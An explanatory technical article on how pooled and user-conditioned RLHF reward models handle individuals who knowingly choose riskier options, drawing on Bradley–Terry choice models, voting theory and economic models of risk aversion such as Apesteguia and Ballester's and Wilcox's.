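# Can a user-conditioned reward model represent one person's choice of a riskier option?

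## What a reward model learns when people choose differently

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an option or an answer. Developers of AI assistants train one on people's choices. A person compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and from many thousands of these choices the model learns scores that tend to be higher for the answers people pick. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method relies on comparisons because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it.

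Most RLHF systems still learn a single scoring function for everybody, according to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on personalised alternatives. This is called a pooled reward model, and the order it gives the options is the population-average ranking. A user-conditioned reward model also uses information about the user, so the same option can score high for one person and low for another. The two kinds of model rank options differently where people disagree for good reasons, such as when someone knowingly takes a risk with their own health, money or career.

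### From choices to scores

The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of option A. The probability that someone chooses A over B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the gap between two scores, it gives 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the gap is 1, and about 95% when the gap is 3. Adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a recorded choice carries information only about the difference between two scores. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) stresses this limit.

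Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises a loss, summed over all the choices in the data:

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

A choice adds 0.01 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 99%, 0.69 if it assigned 50%, and 4.6 if it assigned 1%, so confident errors increase the loss the most.

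Nothing in this loss identifies who made each choice, even though the formula comes from a theory about individuals. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that in the psychologist Duncan Luce's theory of choice, each person has their own values, which explain that person's choice probabilities. RLHF applies the formula to a whole population instead. Shirali and colleagues also prove that when each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, the population's combined choices do not in general follow one.

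### Self-regarding choices and riskier options

A self-regarding choice is one whose main consequences fall on the person who makes it. Mill held in his 1859 chapter *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual* that a person should have perfect freedom "to do the action and stand the consequences" where the conduct affects nobody else's interests. The definition here is looser than Mill's condition because hardly any choice affects only the chooser. A patient left disabled by surgery, for example, usually has a family. If 85 people out of 100 prefer a quieter life, that is very weak evidence about what the other 15 ought to want, whereas the same split over the answer to a sum would mean that the 15 had probably miscalculated.

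The riskier of two options is the one that people with low risk aversion prefer and people with high risk aversion reject. Economists measure this trait with a number called the risk aversion parameter. The riskier option usually has more widely spread outcomes, but it need not be a bad option. Suppose the city hospital offers an operation that cures seven patients in ten and does lasting harm to three, while the county hospital's version cures five and harms five. Anyone who would rather be well than ill will pick the city hospital, whatever their risk aversion, because its operation offers a better chance of a cure and a smaller chance of harm. If the alternative is instead a drug treatment that reliably brings moderate relief, the city operation offers a better chance of full health but also a greater chance of lasting harm, and sensible people will choose differently.

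### One hundred patients

Take one hundred patients with the same condition who face that last choice, all equally well informed. Eighty-five choose the treatment and fifteen choose the operation. A developer trains a pooled reward model on the hundred choices. Write d for the treatment's score minus the operation's. The loss is

$$L(d) = -85 \log \sigma(d) - 15 \log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

and its derivative is 100σ(d) − 85. Setting that to zero gives σ(d) = 0.85, so

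$$d = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = \ln\frac{85}{15} \approx 1.73.$$

The trained model gives every patient, including each of the fifteen, an 85% chance of choosing the treatment and a 15% chance of choosing the operation. More data of the same kind will not change this, because a hundred thousand patients who split in the same proportion produce the same 1.73.

The model describes the crowd correctly. A hospital manager booking theatre time for the next hundred patients should plan for about fifteen operations. But one of those fifteen may be a patient who has thought about the decision for months and would choose the operation every time. The model gives a 15% chance to a choice this patient was certain to make. Because the formula uses one set of scores for everybody, it can only treat that choice as noise, as if the patient shared the common preference for the treatment and happened to choose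 differently this once.

The data can't show whether that reading is right. If 15 patients firmly prefer surgery and 85 firmly prefer the drug, their choices leave the same record as 100 patients who all lean towards the drug but would each pick surgery 15% of the time. With one anonymous choice per patient, no training method can tell these populations apart. The pooled model gives every patient a 15% chance of choosing surgery, which is correct for everyone in the second population. It is wrong for everyone in the first, although for the 85 it still predicts the right choice, with too little confidence.

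*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) states the same problem formally. A pooled model estimates users' average probability of preferring an option and ignores how much that probability varies between users. The paper illustrates the effect with a game in which a player picks an option on behalf of a randomly drawn person. A player who must pick before learning who the person is does best by always picking the majority's favourite, which succeeds 85% of the time among the hundred firm patients. Picking at random in the proportions 85 to 15 succeeds only 74.5% of the time. A player who first learns who the person is, and knows what that person prefers, succeeds every time.

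The minority's share tends to shrink further when developers train an assistant using the scores. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the assistant's starting probability for each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add to one. Suppose an assistant starts out equally likely to recommend the treatment or the operation. After training, it recommends the operation 15% of the time at β = 1, about 3% of the time at β = 2, and about once in 5,800 times at β = 5. Some developers reduce each pair to a majority vote before training starts, which removes the fifteen patients' choices from the data entirely.

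### Pooled training as a voting rule

With only two options, the pooled ranking follows the majority, but with more it follows Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to another option from the menu. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for RLHF reward models that use Bradley–Terry training on choices with hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices without reaching the model as an input, such as who the person is or which criterion they had in mind.

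Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case of unlimited data and unrestricted scores. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each option's score is zero. This happens exactly when the option's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual chance, which is its Borda count. An option's average predicted chance rises with its score, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. They trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s.

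Borda count tends to rank an option that nobody much minds above one that some people love and others refuse, and a riskier option may well divide people in this way. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three equal groups of readers. One group strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Borda count narrowly ranks the medium summary first, even though its average value across the groups is the lowest of the three lengths.

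The rule does not always count against the risky option, because the result also depends on the other options available. For example, the hundred patients might be offered five more therapies. Eighty-five rank the drug treatment first, the operation second and the five therapies below, while fifteen rank the operation first, the five therapies next and the drug treatment last. The drug treatment wins 85% of the time against each of its six rivals. The operation wins 15% of the time against the drug treatment and always against the other five, an average of about 86%. The pooled model therefore ranks the operation above the drug treatment, although 85 of the 100 patients prefer the drug treatment. The model still does not represent individual patients, and its error now affects the eighty-five instead of the fifteen.

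Comparisons also don't show how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant, most of whose users are well off and mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' choices together teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed it. They prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking of options by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

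Their partial remedy is distributional preference learning, which gives each option a spread of scores in place of a single one. In the simpler version every option has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people choose A over B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method does detect disagreement. On a dataset in which some raters judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves accounted for. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, and the model had no access to which criterion each rater had used.

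This is of limited use for the fifteen patients. A distributional model trained on enough comparisons could show that opinions of the operation vary widely, but it has no input for the user, so it gives the same spread to everyone. Poddar and colleagues object that the method captures uncertainty about the reward but cannot accurately predict a particular user's reward. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, so it ignores the fact that the patients who think highly of the operation are the ones who think little of the drug.

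Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest ranking answers by the low end of their spread of scores, which penalises answers that raters disagree about. This worked well against prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25% of the prompts, and the better of their two cautious versions did so on 13%. But the method could make matters worse for the operation. Raters disagree about it because it suits some patients and not others, and ranking by the low end would push it further down for all of them.

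### The option and the answer

In the example of the hundred patients, the scores are for medical options. An assistant's reward model mostly scores texts, and the person comparing them is usually a hired annotator with no illness at stake, so a label may not show which option the annotator would choose. Suppose a patient writes that they have decided on the operation and asks how to prepare. One answer covers fasting, medication and questions for the surgeon, and the other urges the patient to reconsider. Many people who would never have the operation might still prefer the practical answer because it deals with what the patient asked. A pooled model could then serve the fifteen who would choose the operation well. If the patient instead asks which option to take, and each answer recommends a different one, the full 85-to-15 split can return. When an assistant acts on the patient's behalf,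 for instance by booking the surgeon, the reward model scores the option itself.

Some evidence suggests that people judge answers and options differently. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisors and later selected advisors for new tasks. Between the two stages, their preferences shifted towards advisors that recommended the decision matching their own values. They were also more likely to decline AI help altogether when the task was to delegate an action than when it was to get advice. So labels on answers may not accurately predict what someone wants done.

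In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), each subject made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. An AI agent given those choices predicted 74% of the subject's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent given instructions the subject had written. The quality of prose can't affect a choice between lotteries, so these choices are a cleaner test of whether a model has captured a person's taste for risk.

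### Expressing a ranking and learning it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, asks whether the goal of a reward model should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility or some robust aggregate. For choices that affect only the person making them, the individual's utility is the obvious candidate. The questions for any proposed model are then whether it can express that person's ranking and whether training will make it do so.

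A model can express a ranking if some setting of its parameters produces that ranking. The pooled model cannot express both groups' rankings, because its single gap d cannot be positive for eighty-five patients and negative for the other fifteen. A model with a separate gap for each user can express both. With gaps of +5 for the eighty-five and −5 for the fifteen, the total loss on the hundred choices falls from about 42 to less than 1.

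Whether training reaches such a setting depends on the data and the optimiser. The low loss is useful for a new patient only if information available about that patient before the choice separates the fifteen from the eighty-five. Otherwise, 85% remains the best available prediction. Even when that information exists, the model may not learn to use it, as in posterior collapse. Overall accuracy can hide this failure. The relevant measure is performance on disagreement pairs, the pairs of options on which a given person's choice differs from the majority's. If such pairs make up 2% of a test, a model can get every one wrong and still be 98% accurate.

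## How a taste for risk enters a Bradley–Terry score

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses a choice between restaurants to show that two people with the same values and beliefs can choose differently because they differ in their attitude to risk. Nate and Kate can each try an excellent new restaurant that takes no reservations or book a table at a mediocre old one. Both value a dinner at the new place more than twice as much as a dinner at the old one, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting in. Nate tries the new place and Kate books the old one. An AI assistant that knew only how much each of them liked the restaurants, and the odds of a table, could not make the right plan for both.

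Suppose an evening without a table scores 0, dinner at the old place 1 and dinner at the new place 2.5. With a 0.5 chance of a table, trying the new place scores 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 on average, which is more than the certain 1 from the old place. This average correctly predicts Nate's choice but not Kate's. A reward model can represent Kate's choice in two ways, which make different predictions about her other choices.

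### Whole options and averaged outcomes

The first way is to give each whole option a single score. For Kate, "book the old place" gets 2 and "try the new place at even odds" gets 1, and for Nate the scores are reversed. This works for any ranking without cycles, because the lowest option can get 1, the next one 2, and so on. A neural network that takes a description of an option, including its odds, and returns one number scores options this way. If it also takes information about the user, it can represent that user's preference for the riskier option without any theory of risk.

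The drawback is that nothing in the model relates one option's score to another's. Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third diner, Tate, who doesn't mind risk but dislikes the food at the new place. Like Kate, Tate books the old place, so the same two scores fit them both. If the new place starts taking reservations, only Kate will want to go there. A model with a free score for every option has to learn this difference from further choices.

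The second way is to score the outcomes and average them by their probabilities:

$$U(\text{option}) = \sum_i p_i\, u(\text{outcome}_i).$$

Economists call this expected utility. A developer can adopt it unintentionally by scoring results after they happen and training an assistant to earn the highest average score. The odds then matter only because they determine how often each outcome occurs.

In this form, a person's attitude to risk has to be represented in u, as curvature when the outcomes are money. Someone with u(m) = m is indifferent between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. For someone with u(m) = √m, the $50 has a utility of about 7.1 and the toss only 5, because the function flattens and the second $50 adds less than the first. If the function steepens instead, the person prefers the toss.

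The same method works where no money is involved. If Kate's score for the old restaurant rises from 1 to 1.5, booking it scores higher than trying the new one, which scores 1.25. For the hundred patients choosing between an operation and a drug treatment, if full health scores 1 and lasting harm scores 0, an operation that cures seven in ten is worth 0.7. A patient prefers the operation if they score moderate relief from the drug below 0.7. The fifteen who chose surgery score that relief below 0.7, and the other eighty-five score it above.

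Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against building risk attitudes into utility this way. Kate's 1.5 no longer measures how much she would enjoy the meal, and the model no longer represents what she has in common with Nate. These losses matter for explaining her choices, but may be acceptable in a model that only has to predict them. Their other objection is more serious for prediction, because it concerns choices that no values of u can reproduce.

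### Choices that no average can express

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. People choose first between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people choose A over B and D over C. Let the utility of $0 be zero, and let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means that u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, or 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. Preferring D to C means that 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. These inequalities contradict each other, whatever values u₁ and u₅ take.

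The conflict is just as strong when the Bradley–Terry model turns scores into probabilities. The score gap between A and B is 0.11u₁ − 0.10u₅, and so is the gap between C and D. A model that gives someone an 80% chance of choosing A over B must therefore give the same person an 80% chance of choosing C over D. More data about the user can't change this, because the constraint comes from scoring each bet as an average over its outcomes. A model that can score each whole bet independently of its outcomes' scores doesn't have this constraint.

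One repair, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function of probability to a person's utilities and beliefs. The person starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by this function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. If it squares them, the person gives less weight to good outcomes that may not happen. Kate's chance of a table then counts as 0.25, so trying the new place is worth 0.625 and she books the old one, even though her utilities are the same as Nate's. Squaring also produces the Allais choices whenever $5 million has between about 1.2 and 3 times the utility of $1 million.

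One can also defend expected utility by describing outcomes in more detail. For example, winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in a bet that would probably have failed anyway. But if the same sum can have a different utility in every bet, the averaged score is as unconstrained as a score for the whole option and predicts as little about new options.

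Clatterbuck and colleagues find the evidence too mixed to assume that any of these theories is true of a particular user, and they favour learning the reward function from data. Still, a single number for how much risk someone will bear is appealing, and economists have long estimated one by putting expected utility into the Bradley–Terry formula. This method can fail even when expected utility perfectly describes a person's choices.

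### How more risk aversion can predict more gambling

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) starts with a choice between gamble x, which pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, and option y, which pays $5 for certain. The gamble pays $6.90 on average, so someone who ignores risk will take it, while someone cautious will take the $5.

For the person's utility they use the standard family with constant relative risk aversion:

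$$u_\omega(m) = \frac{m^{1-\omega}}{1-\omega} \ \text{ for } \omega \neq 1, \qquad u_1(m) = \ln m.$$

The risk aversion parameter is ω. At ω = 0, utility is a straight line and the person ignores risk, while higher values make the line curve more. "Constant relative" means that multiplying all the prizes by the same factor never changes which option the person prefers. In this pair, people with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble and those above it prefer the $5.

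Now use expected utility as the score in the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of choosing the gamble is σ(U(x) − U(y)).

| ω | U(x) | U(y) | U(x) − U(y) | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.90 | 5.00 | 1.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 3.35 | 4.47 | −1.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 4.71 | 5.98 | −1.27 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −0.20 | −0.70 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.003 | −0.30 | 0.43 |

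The probability of taking the gamble falls, as it should, until ω reaches about 0.75. It then rises again, so the model predicts that a very cautious person will take the gamble almost half the time.

Splitting the gap into the gamble's expected loss and expected gain shows why. Someone who takes the gamble has a 90% chance of ending up with $1 instead of $5, and a 10% chance of $60 instead of $5. At ω = 0.75, the expected loss is 1.78 units of utility and the expected gain is 0.52. At ω = 4, the loss is 0.298 and the gain is 0.0003, a ratio of about 1,100 to 1. By any sensible reading, this person now overwhelmingly prefers the $5. But both numbers have shrunk, and the logistic function depends only on the difference between them. *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2014) gives the same intuition that as the utility function becomes more curved, the utilities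 of all the prizes move closer together, and the model distinguishes less sharply between the options.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this result is general. Whenever one of two gambles is riskier, the probability of choosing it rises with ω once ω passes some level. Part of the proof uses the fact that, if every prize is at least $1, all the utilities tend to zero as ω grows, and so does the gap. Since some people prefer the safer gamble, the gap is negative at some ω and must then rise to approach zero. The theorem also covers utility with constant absolute risk aversion, the other standard family, in which adding the same sum to every prize leaves the preference unchanged. It holds for any noise that affects the two utilities independently and with the same distribution, not only for noise that produces the logistic function.

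People with different values of ω can therefore produce the same record of choices. Someone with ω = 0.32 and someone with ω = 2 both have about a 33% chance of taking the gamble, so even an unlimited number of choices between these two options could not tell them apart. If the certain payment were $2 instead of $5, the same formula would give the first person a 79% chance of taking the gamble and the second 40%, so an assistant that used the wrong one of the two values would recommend the wrong option.

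The model also can't detect caution beyond a certain level, because it never gives the gamble a probability below 22%. A person who refuses the gamble every time will get an estimate of about 0.75, the closest fit, however cautious they really are.

Changing the unit of money changes the predicted choice probabilities, even when people's preferences stay the same. Writing the prizes in cents multiplies every utility by 100 to the power 1 − ω. At ω = 0.5, the gap grows to −11.2, and the predicted probability of choosing the gamble falls to about 1 in 75,000. At ω = 2, the gap shrinks to −0.007, and the probability is very close to 50%.

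A modeller can multiply the gap by a precision parameter λ, making the choice probability σ(λ(U(x) − U(y))). Someone with a high λ nearly always takes the option they prefer, while someone with a λ near zero picks almost at random. But the change of unit rescales the gap by a different amount at every ω, so no single λ can undo the rescaling for everybody.

### Putting the noise on the person's taste

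The standard model adds noise to the utility of each option. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend a random parameter model, which adds it to the person's risk aversion instead. On each occasion the person's ω is a little higher or lower than usual, and they take whichever option is better at that value. Write t for the value of ω at which the two options are equally good, here 0.19. With logistic noise, the probability of choosing the riskier option is

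$$P(x) = \sigma\big(\lambda(t-\omega)\big).$$

This can only fall as a person's usual ω rises, because the whole distribution shifts upwards and less of it remains below t. The unit of money no longer matters either, since t is the same in dollars and cents.

If one option is better at every value of ω, the model gives the other a probability of zero, yet people do sometimes choose a smaller certain payment over a larger one. To fit real data, Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a small chance that a person mistakenly chooses the option they like less.

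They fitted both models to an earlier experiment in which a representative sample of 253 Danish adults made 7,928 choices between pairs of gambles. For the whole group, the standard model gave a risk aversion of 0.661 and the random parameter model 0.752. For the most risk-averse 20%, the estimates were 1.465 and 1.869. The differences were statistically significant, and they grew with risk aversion, as the theorem predicts.

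Apesteguia and Ballester describe the lower figures as biased. Nobody can observe the true parameter, so the data strictly show only that the two models disagree. But the precision estimates suggest that the standard model is at fault. Its λ rose from 0.275 for the whole group to 128.8 for the most risk-averse fifth, while λ in the random parameter model barely changed, from 2.495 to 2.676. It seems unlikely that cautious people are hundreds of times more precise than everyone else. More probably, λ grew to compensate for utility gaps that had almost vanished. When Apesteguia and Ballester held precision at its whole-group value, the standard estimate for the most cautious fifth dropped to 0.712, which made them look almost average, compared with 1.915 in the random parameter model.

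### Measuring the gap against its range

Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, keeps the noise on the utilities and changes the scale. The idea comes from experiments on perception, in which listeners confuse particular tones more often when the experimenter uses a wider range of tones. In Wilcox's contextual utility model, a person judges the gap between two gambles relative to the distance between the best and the worst prize in the pair:

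$$P(x) = \sigma\left(\lambda\,\frac{U(x)-U(y)}{u(\text{best prize})-u(\text{worst prize})}\right).$$

In the example, the fraction is 0.1 − (u($5) − u($1)) / (u($60) − u($1)). The subtracted term rises from 0.07 at ω = 0 to 0.99 at ω = 4, so the fraction falls steadily from 0.03 to −0.89. Converting dollars to cents multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so its value stays the same.

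A mean-preserving spread of a gamble has the same average outcome but more dispersed outcomes. Wilcox proves that if a pair of gambles has three possible prizes and one gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the other, the more risk-averse of two people with equal precision is always more likely to choose the safer gamble.

The model also did well on data from 80 people who had chosen between gambles with several sets of prizes. Wilcox fitted it to two of the sets, in which people mostly took the safer gamble, and used it to predict choices in a third, in which they mostly took the riskier one. It predicted significantly better than the standard model or a random parameter version. Excluding one variant that fitted badly throughout, changing the treatment of noise improved the predictions by up to 113 points of log-likelihood. Replacing expected utility with a rank-dependent theory, a relative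 of Buchak's, improved them by at most 21 points. At least in this experiment, the form of the noise mattered more than the theory of risk for predicting choices in new situations.

The guarantee does not extend beyond three prizes, however. Apesteguia and Ballester give a pair of gambles with five prizes in which the predicted probability of choosing the riskier one is higher at ω = 0.9 than at ω = 0.7. Extreme caution alone does not make refusal certain in this model. In the $5 example the fraction never falls below −0.9, so representing a person who always refuses the gamble requires a high λ as well as a high ω.

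### Which pairs should order people by caution

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that these critics ask for too much. In one of their examples, both gambles pay 4 with probability one third. Otherwise the riskier one pays 9 or 12 with equal chances, and the safer one pays 10. A fairly cautious person prefers the safer gamble. But an extremely cautious person considers almost only the worst outcome, which is 4 in both, so barely prefers either. Under constant relative risk aversion, the preference for the safer gamble is strongest at a risk aversion of 6 and weakens above that. If choices become more random as a preference weakens, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble should rise again, and a model that predicts this is not wrong.

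Keffert and Schweizer propose a weaker test based on the strength of each person's preference in money. They measure this as the sum that would have to be added to every prize of the worse gamble to make it as good as the better one. The sum counts as negative when the riskier gamble is the better one. The test requires the probability of choosing the riskier gamble to fall with risk aversion only for pairs in which this sum rises with risk aversion throughout. They also build a choice model that uses the sum directly as the difference between the gambles' scores.

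The weaker test doesn't rescue the standard model. A choice between a gamble and a certain payment always meets the condition, so the $5 example still counts against it. For that pair the sum rises from −$1.90 at ω = 0 to $1.60 at ω = 0.5 and $3.83 at ω = 4. All three alternatives then put people in the right order:

| ω | Random parameter model (λ = 1) | Contextual utility (λ = 5) | Money premium (λ = 1) |
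|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The values of λ are arbitrary and mean something different in each model, so only the direction down each column is informative.

Keffert and Schweizer reanalyzed the Danish data, estimating a separate risk aversion for each of the 253 people. When they gave everyone the same noise level, the standard model compressed all its estimates into the range −1 to 1. When they let the noise level vary by person, its estimates mostly agreed with those of the other models. The other models gave similar estimates under both assumptions, and none of them clearly fitted best. Keffert and Schweizer's reply therefore narrows the theoretical complaint, but they agree with Apesteguia and Ballester that, in practice, the standard model should not be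 used with one noise level for everyone.

A different repair has a related problem. It scores each gamble by its certainty equivalent, the certain sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. These scores order people correctly when one option is a certain payment, but with constant relative risk aversion they did not do so in any of the 36 Danish pairs that involved real risk. For one participant, the fit had two peaks, one at a risk aversion near 1 and a slightly higher one at 3.23. The alternative models put this person's risk aversion near 1, so the certainty-equivalent model's best fit of 3.23 was probably wrong.

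### A user variable as a risk dial

A user-conditioned reward model might represent caution in a similar way. The model infers a hidden vector z, the user variable, from a person's earlier choices, and one component of z could lower the scores of riskier options as it increases. The claims below about such a component are inferences from the economics, because the theorem concerns utilities with a fixed formula and a single parameter, whereas a neural network can give any score to any option.

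If a developer builds expected utility into the model, with a separate ω for each user and the same noise for everyone, the theorem applies directly. Beyond some level of risk aversion, the predicted probability of choosing the riskier option will start to rise again, so the most cautious users will look moderate or erratic. With a free neural score, the theorem does not determine whether this reversal occurs. The network can learn a score gap that falls steadily as z rises, but the training loss encourages this only at values of z represented by users in the data. Few users are extremely cautious or extremely bold, so predictions at the extremes rely mostly on extrapolation. A developer can check for a reversal by holding a pair of options fixed and tracking the predicted probability as z varies across its range. Pairs in which one option has a certain outcome suit this check best, because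 a reversal may be correct for some other pairs.

A score of the form a(option) + z·b(option) avoids the reversal, because the gap between two options is linear in z and so can only move one way as z increases. Some models built on learned reward features have this form. Apesteguia and Ballester prove the corresponding result for mean-variance utility, which scores a gamble by its average minus ω times its variance. But a linear score can still make implausible predictions. With this formula, a free ticket with an even chance of $10 or nothing has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so at ω = 1 it scores −20. Having no ticket scores 0, so the model predicts that a cautious person will turn down a ticket that can't lose them money.

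A single risk parameter may also be too few. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which a utility function that curves in only one direction can't explain. A model with several components in z, or one that also takes the subject of the choice as input, could treat the two decisions differently. It would need examples of both kinds of decision from the user or from similar people.

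A user variable that changes the gap between two scores can change both which option a person prefers and how consistently they choose it. When Wilcox fitted the standard model separately to 53 people who had each made 500 choices, the precision of a person's choices, λ, rose almost exponentially with their risk aversion, increasing roughly seventyfold for each increase of 1 in risk aversion. A similar pattern in a learned z would be hard to interpret, because the same component could reflect caution, consistency or the scale of the scores.

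Choices from a single pair can't separate these. Take two people who each pick the riskier option 30% of the time when the point of indifference is t = 0. In the random parameter model, one could have ω = 1 and a low precision of 0.85, and the other ω = 0.2 and a precision of 4.24. Now offer both of them a pair with better odds, for which t = 1. The first person takes the riskier option half the time and the second does so 97% of the time. Two pairs are enough to recover both numbers if the probabilities are known exactly:

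$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{logit} P_1 - \operatorname{logit} P_2}{t_1 - t_2}, \qquad \omega = t_1 - \frac{\operatorname{logit} P_1}{\lambda},$$

where logit P = ln(P/(1 − P)). In practice each probability has to be estimated from choices, and a person may face a decision such as major surgery only once. The model then has to rely on the person's choices in other matters, or on what it has learned from other people.

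## Telling a deliberate risky choice from a mistake

Suppose a record shows that a patient chose an operation over drug treatment. Perhaps the patient thought about it for months and wanted the better chance of full health. But they may also have ticked the wrong box, misread a 3 in 10 chance of lasting harm as 3 in 100, decided while in an unusually good mood, or answered on their father's behalf. The Bradley–Terry model receives the same training example in every case, with the operation marked as chosen and the drug treatment as rejected.

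A few mistaken choices have little effect on a pooled reward model, because it is trained on many thousands of choices. A user-conditioned reward model may have only a handful from each person, so one mistake can make a cautious user look like a risk-taker. But a developer who assumes that unusual choices are mistakes will discard the evidence that a user really does differ from the majority.

The patient's choice fits both a bold person who chose well and a cautious person who chose badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that looking for the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour isn't enough to tell such cases apart. To decide between them, a developer needs either an assumption about how people make mistakes or some further observation.

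### Observations that separate the cases

The simplest further observation is a repeat of the question. Suppose 15% of patients prefer the operation and choose it 95% of the time, while the rest prefer the drug but choose the operation by mistake 10% of the time. When a patient chooses the operation once, the probability that they really prefer it is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.95}{0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.85 \times 0.10} \approx 0.63.$$

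If they choose it a second time, the probability rises to 0.94, and after a third time it is above 0.99.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent of each other. But a mood can last all afternoon, and a patient who misread the leaflet will repeat the error until someone corrects it. Asking the questions days or weeks apart deals with the mood but not with the misreading.

Repetition may also remove fewer odd choices than one would expect. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects faced the same lottery choices several times. The share who violated the independence axiom, the expected utility rule that the Allais choices break, fell only from 32% to 25%. If these violations had been careless slips, practice should have removed more of them, although some subjects may have repeated a misunderstanding.

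Varying the odds gives more information than repeating one question. In *Beyond money*, Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022) gave 304 adults 120 different choices between a certain payment of $3 to $7 and a gamble whose average payout ranged from half to three times the certain payment. People usually take the gamble more often as it improves, so the researchers could estimate the ratio of average payout to certain payment at which each person would take it half the time. A single mistaken choice stands out against the other 119. The researchers could not find this ratio for 41 participants, in some cases because the person always took the certain payment, which shows that the person was cautious but not how cautious.

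Even varying the odds can't always distinguish a preference from a misreading of the odds. As before, full health scores 1 and lasting harm scores 0. One patient scores the drug's moderate relief at 0.65 and reads the odds correctly, so they choose the operation whenever it cures more than 65% of patients. Another scores the relief at 0.80 but overestimates every chance of a cure by 15 percentage points. This patient also switches at 65%, so the two make the same choices. But the second would turn down an operation that cures 70% of patients if they understood the odds. A reward model that fits both records perfectly will recommend the wrong treatment to one of them. Asking each patient how many people in ten the operation cures would reveal the difference.

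Researchers routinely include checks for mistakes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* excluded people who failed a comprehension quiz and included some pairs in which one lottery was better whatever the person's attitude to risk. A taste for risk can't explain choosing the worse lottery in such a pair, so that choice is evidence of a slip or a misunderstanding.

If a patient was answering for their father, a stated reason would reveal it, but none of these checks would, because the patient might understand the odds and choose consistently. It matters whom a choice is for because, as Reeck and colleagues note, doctors choose differently for themselves than for their patients. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, cite similar differences between managers' decisions about their own money and their company's. An assistant that books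 travel for a whole family from one account will mix choices made for different people unless someone tells it whom each booking is for.

### Ways to measure a risk attitude

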